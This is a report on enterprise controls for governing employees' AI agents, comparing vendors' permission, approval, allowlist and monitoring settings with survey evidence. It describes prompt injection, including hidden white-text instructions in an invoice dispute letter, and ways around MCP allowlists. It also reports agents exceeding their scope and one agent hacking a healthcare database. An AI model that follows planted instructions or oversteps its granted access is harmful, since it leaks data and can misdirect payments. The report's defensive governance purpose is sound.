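# The Controls Organizations Need from Vendors to Govern Employees' AI Agents

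## What employees' agents do and who can limit them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools to do things like read files, call business software or browse the web. Companies that first sold chatbots to employers now also sell agents, which are already common at work, according to surveys. An employee can give an agent a whole job, such as preparing the monthly sales report, and come back later for the result. Meanwhile, the agent opens company documents, queries company systems and perhaps sends messages, often under the employee's account.

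An organization that buys an agent product (the customer) cannot rewrite the software. The customer's administrator manages the product's settings for the whole organization, but can choose only among the settings that the vendor, the company that supplies the product, has built. Vendors often release controls after the features they govern. If the vendor offers no setting to control a behaviour, the customer has to accept it, find a way to block it from outside the product, or do without the product.

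### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot takes a prompt and returns text. If it drafts an email with a wrong figure, the error has no effect until a person pastes the draft into a mail program and sends it. An agent works in a loop. Its language model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the model proposes the next action. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes one example, in which Claude makes a plan, splits a complex request into subtasks, runs code, works on several subtasks in parallel where that helps, and delivers finished files.

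To do any of this in company systems, an agent needs connectors, which let it read from or write to other systems, such as email or a shared drive. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A program called an MCP server offers the agent a set of tools, such as "search invoices" or "send message", and the agent calls them as needed.

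Some of those calls only read data, while others are write actions, which change something outside the conversation, such as by sending a message or editing a record. Claude Cowork doesn't treat a connector's tool as read-only unless the connector labels it that way, and Anthropic notes that most custom connectors don't have these labels.

Agents can also start without anyone launching them directly. Claude Cowork runs scheduled tasks even when no employee's device is online. An agent built in ChatGPT can start on a schedule, on a signal from another program, or whenever someone posts in a chosen Slack channel, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. The person whose message starts a run may never have seen the agent's instructions.

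Chatbots and agents are becoming harder to tell apart. Anthropic combined its chatbot and agent for individual subscribers in September 2026 (*Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*) and for large customers in October (*Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*, 2026). The employee describes what they need, and Claude decides whether to give a quick answer or carry out a task. Microsoft keeps separate names for chat and the agent but puts them on one screen. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) describes software that recommends moving a complex request from chat to the agent and transfers it if the employee agrees. A company rule that permits chatbots and forbids agents is hard to apply to products like these.

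### The main products

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. It reads and writes files in folders the employee connects, uses connectors and a browser, and produces spreadsheets, slides and reports. Anthropic extended it from the desktop to phones and the web in July 2026 (Hale, 2026, *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*).

One person can build a ChatGPT workspace agent for a repeated job, and colleagues can run it in ChatGPT or Slack. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of an agent that the company's own accountants use to prepare journal entries and balance-sheet reconciliations at the end of each month. OpenAI also has a separate agent interface inside ChatGPT called ChatGPT Work, which Hale (2026) covered in July in *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work, an AI tool capable of handling workloads*.

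GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and reviewing code, offers Copilot agents to developers. Copilot cloud agent studies a code repository, changes code on a separate branch and can ask colleagues to review the result. *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* contrasts it with agent mode, which edits files directly on the developer's machine. Older documents use the cloud agent's former name, Copilot coding agent, which GitHub still mentions in *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026).

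Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is a different product from Claude Cowork, although it can run on Anthropic's models. It sends email, schedules meetings, posts in Teams and manages files across Microsoft 365. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of the Fortune 500 use it, though that figure doesn't show how many people use it at each company. Microsoft also sells Agent 365, a registry where administrators can see and manage agents from several vendors. Microsoft (2026) reports that organizations have registered more than 50 million agents there since May 2026, though some of those agents may do very little.

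### Where the agent runs

A session, meaning one run of an agent on a task, can take place on the employee's computer or on the vendor's servers. The vendor hosts the language model in both cases, so only the software that opens files, runs code and calls tools changes location.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes how the agent runs in local and cloud sessions. In a local session, the program that drives the agent runs directly on the laptop and reads and writes files there, while any code Claude writes runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the laptop. In a cloud session, both run in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers that lasts only until the session ends. By default, the sandbox cannot reach private addresses on the employer's network. It can reach files on the laptop only through the Claude desktop app and, as Anthropic explains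 elsewhere, only while the app is open on that computer. The contents of those files then go to Anthropic's servers for processing.

Many employers already run security software, such as endpoint detection and response (EDR), on the computers they issue. EDR typically records which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact, and it alerts the security team to suspicious patterns. It can observe a local agent opening files on the laptop, but not a cloud session, which runs on a machine the employer does not own. Office network monitoring can also miss activity in cloud sessions. Anthropic's servers make the connector calls, so a message from the agent can reach the firm's online email service without crossing the firm's network. For those sessions, the employer depends on whatever records the vendor supplies.

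Endpoint software used to be unable to inspect the virtual machine's contents even in local sessions, but Anthropic now lets customers run their own EDR sensor inside it, in beta on macOS and Windows. When a cloud session browses the web through the employee's computer, the traffic does leave from that computer.

Local agents can also escape notice because a vendor's console may not cover them. GitHub's central console shows sessions of the cloud agent, but agents in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, follow the editor's own configuration, and GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* states that GitHub does not manage them. A separate policy can switch agent mode on or off. To see both local and cloud work, a security team has to monitor laptops as well as the vendor's console.

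More of agents' work seems likely to move to the cloud. ChatGPT workspace agents run there. Tasks in Anthropic's combined product run only in the cloud, according to the company's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. A customer that turns on the combined product therefore loses much of what its endpoint software could have shown it about new tasks.

### Who can set a limit

Four parties can narrow what an employee's agent does: the vendor, the customer's administrator, the person who builds a shared agent, and the employee.

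The vendor fixes some limits for all customers. GitHub stops every cloud agent session after 59 minutes, and no customer can extend that. Microsoft does not let Copilot Cowork delete files in OneDrive or SharePoint. The vendor also decides which limits customers can set themselves. For example, administrators currently cannot stop employees from creating Claude Cowork projects, which are workspaces that group tasks with their files and instructions.

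Within that range, the administrator switches the product on or off, chooses the connectors and can allow some groups of employees more than others. Whoever manages access to the ledger or the shared drive can also limit the agent, because an agent generally has the rights of the account it uses. Copilot Cowork, for example, acts under the employee's own sign-in. Microsoft gives the reassurance in *Understand Cowork guardrails and limitations* that Cowork cannot see a file if the employee cannot. But it can reach a great deal that the employee is entitled to see and has never had a reason to open.

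The builder role exists only when colleagues share an agent, and the builder need not work in IT. An executive at the software company Rippling, quoted in OpenAI's launch post, says a sales consultant there built an agent without an engineering team. In ChatGPT, the builder picks the agent's tools, decides whether it must ask before write actions, and chooses whether it uses each user's own account or an agent-owned account, which is a single connection that everyone shares. With a shared connection, a colleague who runs the agent may reach data that their own account can't access. In Slack, the builder has little choice but to use a shared connection, because Slack cannot pause a run while each user signs in, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026).

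The employee describes the task, connects the folders and can stop the work. In Claude Cowork, the employee also chooses, within the administrator's limits, whether to approve each action, let Claude judge which actions are safe, or skip the checks.

These settings can conflict, and products resolve the conflicts differently. In Claude Cowork, when an administrator's setting for connector approvals differs from a role's, the most restrictive one applies. When a person has access to a shared ChatGPT agent through several groups, OpenAI applies the highest level of access any group grants.

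### Ordinary error and prompt injection

Most of the harm that concerns an employer here starts in one of two ways, and the first is ordinary error. In its *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, Microsoft warns that the agent may misread vague instructions, rely on incomplete or outdated company data, or leave a complex task unfinished. Its evaluators also counted wrong recipients and skipped steps as poor results. Chatbots make similar mistakes, but an agent builds later steps on earlier mistakes, and the last step may be sending an email that nobody can retract.

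Agents sometimes do much worse than make small mistakes. In *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, O'Flaherty (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while conducting research. O'Flaherty also reports that experts think similar things could be happening unnoticed inside ordinary businesses, which is a reason to check for them but not evidence that they are happening.

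The other source of harm is prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text hidden in a page, file or message for instructions. This works because the model receives both the employee's request and the documents it opens as text, and it cannot always tell which parts it should obey. An attacker only has to place the text where the agent will read it, without needing a password, and the agent may then act on it with all the access it has. Running the agent in a sandbox protects the employee's computer, but Anthropic points out that it does not change what Claude can read or do through access the employee has granted. Anthropic trains its models against such attacks and screens content for them, but still calls the remaining risk "non-zero".

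Most errors are probably minor and happen by chance, whereas an attacker chooses the target. A control that catches nearly all careless mistakes may therefore do little against an attacker who looks for the case it misses.

### An example: overdue invoices

Suppose a finance analyst at a 300-person hotel linen supplier asks an agent to find overdue invoices in the ledger, check them against a shared drive and email the customers who still owe money. Colleagues use the drive to save payment notices, dispute letters and agreements to pay late. The agent uses the analyst's account to reach the ledger through an MCP server, and the drive and email through ready-made connectors. If the first run goes well, the analyst plans to schedule the task for every Monday.

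The request itself can be ambiguous, since "overdue" might mean 30 days after the invoice date, while some hotels have 60 days to pay. A payment that arrived on Friday may not appear in the ledger until Tuesday. The connector might return only the first 100 of 140 matching invoices, and the agent might treat those as the full list. If the connector also allows write actions, the agent could mark an invoice as paid or write it off. The analyst's account may also have access to payroll records and suppliers' bank details, which are unrelated to the task.

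On the shared drive, the agent could confuse two hotels with similar names or rely on an old spreadsheet. It will not find an extension that a sales manager agreed by phone and never wrote down. The drive also holds documents from outside the firm. A customer's dispute letter might contain an instruction in white type on a white background, invisible to the analyst, to attach the full list of debtors to the agent's reply or to give a different bank account for payments.

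Once the agent sends the emails, these problems reach customers. A hotel that paid last week gets a demand for money, and one customer's balance goes to another customer. If the agent has followed the hidden line, customers pay a thief on instructions sent from the analyst's real address. Microsoft tells its customers not to use Copilot Cowork for financial transactions that bypass approval processes. A payment reminder is not a transaction, but a false one can still lead someone to send money, and the agent can send dozens before the analyst notices.

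A scheduled task repeats any error each time it runs, perhaps while the analyst is on holiday, and a run that keeps retrying a failed step also uses up paid capacity. A colleague in sales then asks for a copy, so the analyst publishes the task as a shared agent. The agent still connects through the analyst's account, so the sales team can now query the ledger with a finance employee's rights.

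## What organizations say they need

Most public evidence about the controls employers want comes from surveys of security staff, and companies that sell security products paid for most of those surveys. The published results mix what people worry about, what their organizations already do and what they would like to have. Only the last of these shows what organizations want, and few surveys asked about it directly.

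### Five surveys and their sponsors

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice, ran three of the surveys that deal most closely with agents. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports its survey for Aembit. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) announces the results of its survey for Zenity, and *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) announces those of its survey for Token Security. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) covers chief information security officers and other security executives. Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), produced with support from Netskope, covers a larger and more mixed group.

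| Survey | Respondents | When they answered | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | September and November 2025 | Security and governance software for agents |
| Baron, for Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | Identity and access management for agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | Software that finds agents and manages their access |
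| Cybersecurity Insiders for Netskope | 1,253 cybersecurity and IT professionals | Early 2026 | Network and cloud security, including for AI traffic |
| Okta | 306 security executives | Data final in June 2026 | Identity management, including for agents |

Zenity, Aembit and Token Security each paid for its survey and helped write the questions, while the association's analysts interpreted the answers. All five surveys were finished before Anthropic combined its chatbot and its agent in autumn 2026.

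None of these sources is specifically about office agents such as Claude Cowork. Baron's respondents reported having agents for task automation (67%), research (52%), software development (50%) and security monitoring (50%), and their companies may have built many of these agents themselves. A company can rewrite an agent it built, so it may not want the same controls as a customer that depends on a vendor's settings.

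### Worries

Excessive access comes up most often. When respondents to Baron's survey described their main concern in their own words, 24% mentioned excessive access and 19% a lack of visibility into what agents do. The percentages were much higher when respondents were given statements to agree or disagree with. 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need, 79% that agents open routes into company systems that are hard to monitor, and 81% that someone could manipulate an agent's prompt to make it reveal credentials. The lower figures are probably a better guide to what was on people's minds, because people tend to agree with statements in questionnaires and much of the agreement here was mild. On excessive access, 53% agreed "somewhat" and 21% "strongly".

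Okta found that 81% of executives were concerned about excessive AI access that nobody properly reviews. But the AI threat they named most often was phishing (61%), ahead of malicious agents (49%), so much of the concern in these reports has little to do with employees' own agents.

When Cybersecurity Insiders asked respondents what they feared most from a runaway agent, the most common answer, at 38%, was that it would move data to an untrusted location. Another 24% chose the deletion of important configurations or code. Other firms seem to share the concern about data. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes a survey of 500 enterprises by the IT services company Infosys and HfS Research, in which only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

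### Scope violations and incidents

Zenity's best-known figure is that 53% of organizations have had agents exceed their intended permissions. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports that these organizations said it happened "occasionally or sometimes", while 8% answered "never". Zenity's chief executive describes violations as routine for nine in ten organizations, apparently counting everyone who did not answer "never".

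Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) defines a scope violation broadly, as an agent going beyond the task, authority or access it was supposed to have. One example is a procurement agent that should only suggest suppliers but emails one of them to request a quote. The agent evidently had technical permission to send email, so no access check failed. The company could have prevented the email by removing that permission or requiring approval before each message.

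Reported incident rates vary with the wording of the question. In the Zenity survey, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and in the Token Security survey a few months later, 65% did. The actual rate is unlikely to have risen that much in that time. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), Token Security's account of its results, shows that its question covered any "AI agent or autonomous workflow", which could include a conventional automated script. Severity varies as well. Cybersecurity Insiders reports that an AI tool had caused an operational problem at 37% of organizations, with 29% calling it a minor nuisance and 8% a significant disruption. These surveys support the claim that agents cause trouble at many companies, but they don't establish a particular rate.

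### Controls already in place

Many companies already ask a person to approve the riskier steps. In the Token Security survey, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and have people review the rest, while 13% let agents run fully autonomously. Although 66% reported clear guardrails on what agents may do, only 11% automatically block an action when an agent exceeds its scope. In that situation, 38% require human approval and 24% require a log entry, so many of these guardrails probably depend on someone noticing a breach.

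Baron asked what protects sensitive agent actions. Policy restrictions were the most common answer (59%), followed by human approval (53%), only logging and later monitoring (39%), and checks while the agent runs (32%).

Cybersecurity Insiders has a much gloomier headline, that 91% of organizations discover what an agent did only after it has acted. In its survey, 9% of respondents said their organization could prevent a risky action, such as an agent deleting a code repository, before it happened. The other 91% includes 24% who could prevent some actions, 35% who would see the action only in logs afterwards and 32% who had no visibility into agents' actions. The headline accurately describes only the 35% who would see the action in logs. Of all respondents, 34% also said they used autonomous agents only in experiments and 10% prohibited them, so some of these respondents may have had little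 to monitor.

The same report found that 23% of respondents enforce AI security mainly at the point of action. That figure comes from a different question, "How are your AI security policies primarily enforced?", which covered AI use in general, including employees who paste text into chatbots. Respondents named one main method, and 31% chose written rules that employees are expected to follow. A company that relies mainly on written rules but also blocks a few actions automatically would not be among the 23%.

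Organizations often don't know which agents they have. In the Token Security survey, 82% had discovered at least one agent or workflow in the past year that the security, IT and governance teams had not known about, and 41% had done so more than once. This doesn't show that 82% have unknown agents now, as the announcement's title claims, because the respondents had already found the agents they reported. Token Security also contrasts the 82% with the 68% who felt confident in their visibility, but a team that found a hidden agent by searching thoroughly may have good reason for its confidence.

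Organizations seem to have weaker controls for retiring agents than for creating them. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 68% of surveyed organizations review agents' permissions, but only 21% have a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% are highly confident that they retire them fully. At the linen supplier, the shared invoice agent could keep querying the ledger through the analyst's account long after the analyst had changed jobs.

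Many companies believe they can stop an agent, but few have practised doing it. Among Baron's respondents, 49% would disable the identity the agent uses, 49% would revoke its active session and 42% would shut down the computing environment it runs in. A customer can't shut down the environment when the agent runs on the vendor's servers. In Okta's survey, 26% could revoke an agent's access within minutes and 55% within hours.

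ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) has a much larger sample. ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, found that 56% of respondents did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 12% had a documented shutdown process that their organization tested regularly. The questions covered all AI systems, not just agents, and respondents who didn't know the answer may have colleagues who do. ISACA has no shutdown software to promote, but it does sell training in AI risk.

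### Controls wanted

Baron asked which capabilities would most improve an organization's ability to expand its use of agents safely, and respondents could choose several:

- real-time visibility into agents' actions: 52%
- clear separation between agent and human identities: 45%
- short-lived access granted for each task: 32%
- standard ways for agents to authenticate: 30%
- better guardrails against misuse through prompts: 30%
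- an immediate kill switch or way to revoke access: 24%

With 228 respondents, chance could move each figure by about six points even in a random sample. The order of the middle options therefore means little, but many more respondents chose visibility than a kill switch. Security staff may still consider a kill switch important, since about half could already disable an agent's identity and people may have picked what they lacked.

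Okta asked executives to rank security features for agents. Control over who has access to agents at any given moment came first for 29%, followed by finding agents and managing their credentials, at 20% each. Okta offered different options from Baron, so the two rankings can't be combined.

Other results are too general to guide a product. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the Token Security respondents prioritized risk management (29%), monitoring (28%) and permission control (19%). *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) cites a KPMG survey in which 75% of large-company leaders named security, compliance and auditability among the most critical requirements, but a vendor could meet all three with very different settings.

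Plans to install a control are somewhat better evidence of demand than survey answers that call a feature desirable. Kiteworks' *Data Security Compliance Risk 2026 Forecast Report* found that 37% of respondents already restricted agents to authorized purposes and another 39% planned to, while 40% had a kill switch and another 34% planned one. Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling sensitive data, got worse results in a second survey a few months later and concluded that the gap had widened. A difference in the samples or questions is a likelier explanation than many companies removing their kill switches in the meantime.

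### How much weight the figures can bear

Sponsors can get results that suit them without falsifying anything, by asking about the problems their products address and leaving out the others. Aembit, Okta and Token Security all manage identities, and identity is prominent in all their surveys. Simko's account ends by presenting identity as the only kind of control that works and Token Security's product as the way to get it.

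The samples may also be skewed, because people who worry about agents, or already work on securing them, may be more willing to answer a survey about them. Cybersecurity Insiders gives a margin of error of 2.8 points for its 1,253 responses, but that margin covers only chance variation, not bias from who chose to answer. Okta's national comparisons rest on very small groups. About 43 of its 306 respondents work in the United States, so its finding that 12% of American executives feel fully aligned with their boards on AI risk represents about five people.

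Figures sometimes conflict even within one publication. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), based on 459 responses, states in one place that 30% of organizations have a kill switch for AI and in another that 21% do. It also reports that 33% send AI access logs to their central security monitoring system, but that only 29% generate such logs. At least some of these figures must be wrong or describe different groups.

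Respondents may also disagree about what an agent is. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises Are in Time-to-Trust Phase as They Build AI Autonomy Foundations*, which reports on a survey for the identity company Strata, acknowledges that the answers show confusion about what counts as an autonomous agent.

Some findings nevertheless recur in surveys with different sponsors. The most consistent is that many organizations don't know which agents they have. Besides the 82% in the Token Security survey, only 47% of the executives Okta surveyed were confident that they could identify all their agents, and Cloud Security Alliance found in the Strata survey that only 21% kept a real-time inventory. These companies all benefit from the finding, but their questions differ enough that one leading question can't explain it.

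Organizations also repeatedly report trouble telling agents from people. Baron reports that 43% of organizations run agents under shared service accounts and 31% under a human user's identity, with some doing both. The headline figure of 68% who cannot clearly distinguish agent activity from human activity includes everyone who did not claim to do so "very clearly". Strata (2026) reports that 28% can trace agents' actions to a responsible person in every environment. Several of the surveys also report doubtful shutdown procedures and agents with too much access. In the Token Security survey, 79% rated context-aware controls important or very important, but this finding has less support elsewhere and closely matches what the sponsor sells.

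### Evidence from sources with less to sell

University researchers Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who work with agents every day and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 67% checked an agent's logs, reasoning or record of steps to review its work. Some interviewees gave agents blanket approval but kept certain tools, commands or credentials off-limits. One third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one in five approved requests by default.

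The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and social media, and software developers are not typical office workers. Still, the developers' use of logs gives the demand for records some support from outside the security industry. The study also complicates the demand for approvals, because people can pay less attention to each request when they receive more of them.

MIT Sloan's *4 areas where companies need AI guardrails* describes research based on interviews with 48 leaders at 28 organizations. The researchers recommend logging what agents do, controlling what they can access and sending some decisions to people. These recommendations are the researchers' conclusions from the interviews, so they don't show how many leaders wanted each control.

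The US government asked for public comments on agent security in 2026. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026) found wide agreement that security concerns are a barrier to adopting agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that the most common recommendation was to combine minimal access, isolation and controls that operate while the agent runs. Security companies such as Palo Alto and Splunk were among those recommending this, so the comments are not necessarily impartial, even though the government requested them.

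The OpenID Foundation (2026), a non-profit standards body, said in its comments that agents and employees should have separate identities. If an agent signs in with an employee's credentials, every log attributes its actions to the employee, and an investigator can't tell which of them acted. Industry coalitions similarly asked that people be able to authorize an agent for a specific task without handing over their main credentials (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*).

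*Beyond Zero* (2026), a paper on company security, asks software vendors to make every online business service work with an external policy system that the customer operates. The customer's system would decide whether to allow an action, and the vendor's product would enforce the decision. A company could then write a rule once instead of setting it separately in each vendor's console. This works only if the vendor sends enough detail about each action for the system to make that decision.

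### The missing questions on networks and spending

Neither Baron's wish list nor Okta's leading priorities include a limit on the network addresses an agent can contact, though such a limit could address the most common fear in the Netskope survey, that data will go to an untrusted place. Kiteworks counts network isolation among its 19 AI governance capabilities, but it measures what companies have installed, not what they say they need. The clearest call for isolation is in the comments to the US government, where Cognition, which makes a coding agent, argued for virtual machines over containers. Containers are a lighter form of isolation in which programs share the core of the host's operating system. Virtual machines protect the host machine but don't by themselves determine which websites an agent can reach.

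Spending limits are also absent from both rankings and from the other three surveys' published findings, probably because the sponsors sell security and surveyed security staff, who rarely pay the AI bill. A survey of finance departments might produce a very different list. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI in companies, does include budget or transaction limits among the necessary controls on agents, and MIT Sloan mentions unexpected operating costs. These two sources are enough to include spending limits in a list of requests, but not to rank them.

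### Fourteen requests

The surveys asked which controls would help, and a company could get some of these from the sponsor instead of the agent's vendor. The list below restates the wishes and the gaps behind them as requests to the vendor. Items within each group are not ranked.

Permissions:

1. Let the administrator decide which employees can use each agent. This was the top choice in Okta's survey.
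2. Give each agent its own identity, separate from any employee's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish even two running copies of the same agent.
3. Grant access for one task and withdraw it when the task ends, as 32% of Baron's respondents wanted.
4. Allow or forbid individual tools and actions, so that an agent can read invoices without being able to change them.
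5. Provide a way to retire an agent that also removes its credentials and connections. The request follows from the shortage of retirement processes; nobody ranked it as a wish.
6. Let the customer's own policy system decide on access, as *Beyond Zero* proposes.

Approvals and shutdown:

7. Require a person's approval for high-risk actions without interrupting routine ones.
8. Check each action against the rules while the agent is running, and block forbidden actions before they take effect.
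9. Stop an agent immediately and revoke its access, with a way to test this beforehand.

Network limits:

10. Restrict the outside addresses an agent can contact. Support for this is mostly indirect, through the fear of data leaving the company.

Spending:

11. Set a budget or transaction limit that an agent cannot exceed. Here the evidence comes from *AGL-1* and not from any survey of customers.

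Records:

12. Maintain a current inventory of agents, with a named owner for each.
13. Show agents' actions as they happen. This was the most popular wish in Baron's survey, with 52%.
14. Keep durable records of the prompt, the steps, the tool calls and the person who started the task. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already makes a full record of agents' actions mandatory, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*.

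## Permissions: who may use which agent, with which tools and accounts

Six of the fourteen requests concern permissions. Vendors answer several of them with role-based access control, in which an administrator grants capabilities to named groups of employees instead of to everyone or to each person separately. An employee who may use an agent may still be blocked from some actions. Suppose the linen supplier's analyst asks an agent to mark an invoice as paid. The agent can't do this if the company has switched it off, if the analyst's role leaves out the agent, the ledger connector or the tool that edits invoices, if the details of the edit break a rule, or if the ledger rejects the edit.

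### From the company's switch to the ledger

Claude Cowork is on by default for most business customers, and an owner who turns it off removes it for everyone in the organization. Anthropic has a second switch for cloud sessions, which is on by default for its Team plan and off by default for its Enterprise plan. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT workspace agents, they were off by default for Enterprise customers.

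GitHub offers finer control, because a large company can enable Copilot cloud agent in only some of its "organizations", each of which has its own members and code. The company can select organizations by a label, such as a compliance tier, but GitHub checks the labels only once, when the administrator sets the policy. If one of these organizations later starts to handle payment data and the company changes its label, the agent stays enabled there.

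On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, an administrator creates a role such as "Finance", chooses its capabilities and assigns it to a group, which can come from the company's staff directory. Anthropic now lists 31 capabilities, including Cowork, Cowork in the cloud and scheduled tasks. *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from Harmonic Security, which offers help with securing Claude, puts the number in September at 19. A role set to "All capabilities" gains each new one automatically, so an administrator who chose that option in September may have granted 12 more without reviewing them.

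These custom roles affect only employees whose account type is "Custom". Employees with the ordinary "User" type keep whatever the company has switched on, so the roles restrict nobody if every employee has that type. OpenAI's roles have separate permissions for running an agent, building one, publishing one, and publishing one with a shared connection.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide*, enabling a connector for Claude still made it available to the whole company in April 2026. A company can now set each connector to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each role, so it can let finance use the ledger without giving sales access. These settings don't cover connectors that employees run locally.

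The same three settings apply to each tool within a connector. In an example from Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans*, a role can search Jira, a system for tracking work, but do nothing else there. Claude doesn't receive the blocked tools, so if an employee asks it to create a ticket, it answers that it has no tool for that. Similarly, the supplier could let the agent search invoices but not change them.

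OpenAI lets administrators switch an app's read and write actions on or off. They can also choose in advance whether to accept all actions the app gains later, only those that read data, or none. An update to a ledger connector, for example, could add the ability to issue refunds. It is less clear who controls actions for workspace agents. According to OpenAI's security overview from April, administrators control which actions are available, but according to its newer *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, each agent's builder chooses. Both could be right if builders choose within the administrator's limits, and customers can check this before relying on it by having a test agent try a forbidden action.

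OpenAI also lets customers restrict the details of an action, which Anthropic's role settings don't allow. A builder describes a rule in ordinary language, for example that the agent may send email only to addresses at one domain, then reviews the rule ChatGPT generates from that description. Administrators can set similar limits for the whole workspace. The rules apply only to the agent's requests, not to the results. In OpenAI's example, a rule against searching email for "confidential" doesn't stop another search from returning an email containing that word.

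Limiting the agent to a list of permitted recipients would do little to protect the invoice task. The agent has to write to dozens of hotels with different domains, so someone would have to maintain a long list. The rule would still allow a reminder containing a thief's bank details, because the reminder would go to a real customer.

Last, the ledger applies its own permissions. If the analyst's account can't write off invoices, no setting at the AI vendor can change that. This is the only layer that doesn't depend on the AI vendor, but it can be too coarse. The analyst may need to edit invoices by hand, and the ledger will then let the agent edit them too, because it uses the same account.

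OpenAI partly fills that gap by letting Enterprise customers withhold content from the agent that the employee could open. For Google Drive, administrators can allow or block whole shared drives, but not single folders or files. To give the agent the payment notices without giving it customers' dispute letters, the supplier would have to move the letters to another drive.

### When roles disagree

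A request has to pass every layer, so a strict setting in one layer usually can't be undone in another. Within the role layer, however, Anthropic and OpenAI give an employee in several groups everything that any of their roles allows, so one role can't take away what another grants.

Suppose the supplier gives all employees a "Standard" role that blocks the ledger and gives the finance team an additional role that allows access to it. The administrator then creates a "Cowork pilot" role for ten salespeople and turns on Cowork, but doesn't change the connector settings, which default to "Needs approval" in a new role. The ledger is now "Blocked" in one of the salespeople's roles and "Needs approval" in the other. Anthropic applies the more permissive setting, so Claude can call the ledger for them if they confirm each call. Applying the stricter setting would have kept the ledger blocked.

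Whether salespeople get any data then depends on the ledger, which will reject those who have no account there. Blocking the connector for the whole organization would also block it for finance, so the administrator has to block it in the pilot role too. Anthropic's role editor shows a warning when roles have conflicting settings for a connector, and the "View effective role" screen lists what an employee can use and which role grants it.

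If a role's setting conflicts with the organization-wide policy, the stricter one applies, so a finance role set to "Always allow" can't remove a prompt that the policy requires.

No role can restore a feature turned off with Anthropic's organization switch. In ChatGPT, however, the workspace setting for many features is only a default for roles that don't choose their own value, as OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* explains. A role set to "On" still grants the feature, so an administrator who turns it off for the workspace also has to check the custom roles.

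When roles add together, putting someone in another group never takes away access they already had, but exceptions are awkward. A company that wants to give a connector to all engineers except contractors needs separate groups for the two, because a "Contractor" role can't remove access that another role grants. One way around this is OpenAI's Lockdown Mode role, which restricts features that use the network, such as live web search and agent mode, even when an ordinary role allows them.

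When a developer's Copilot licences come with conflicting settings, GitHub applies the more permissive setting in some cases and the stricter one in others. If the licences come from two organizations in the same enterprise and only one allows the cloud agent, the developer can use it everywhere. If they come from two different enterprises and only one allows the agent, the developer normally can't use it. Even within one enterprise, GitHub applies the stricter setting for a few policies it considers sensitive, such as access to Copilot usage metrics.

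GitHub also has a settings file that controls, for example, whether developers can skip approval prompts. The company chooses which settings teams may change. In an example from GitHub (2026), an "AI Pioneers" team can skip prompts while everyone else follows the company default. Because GitHub gives someone on several teams the least restrictive value, a pioneer who also belongs to the payments team can skip prompts while working on payments code.

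### Approved MCP servers

Any employee with some technical skill can connect an agent to an MCP server that the company has never examined. An allowlist, which lists the only servers agents may use, prevents this if the agent's software enforces it. GitHub made allowlists for MCP servers generally available in August.

According to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026), an administrator can identify a remote server by its web address, and a server on the developer's computer by the exact command and arguments that start it. A rule can also match a server's name, but GitHub offers this only for convenience, because users choose the names and could give an unapproved server an approved one. When rules come from several layers, a server has to pass all of them, and the software blocks any server whose configuration it can't verify.

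GitHub enforces these lists in the Copilot app, its command-line tool and Visual Studio Code, but not in the cloud agent. A company configures the cloud agent's MCP servers for each repository or in a custom agent's profile. A company can host the settings file on GitHub or install it on each computer, but GitHub warns that with the second option, a computer without the file has no restriction. An older method checks only whether a server's name or ID matches one in a company catalogue. GitHub acknowledges in *MCP private registry enforcement* that developers can bypass this check by editing a configuration file.

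Claude has a similar allowlist for company-managed computers. Harmonic Security recommends installing the list through the company's device-management software and, like GitHub, advises against matching servers by name. Settings on the device don't apply to Claude's cloud sessions. With either vendor, an allowlist approves the server as a whole, so if the supplier approves its ledger server, it still needs a separate setting for the tool that edits invoices.

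### The four vendors compared
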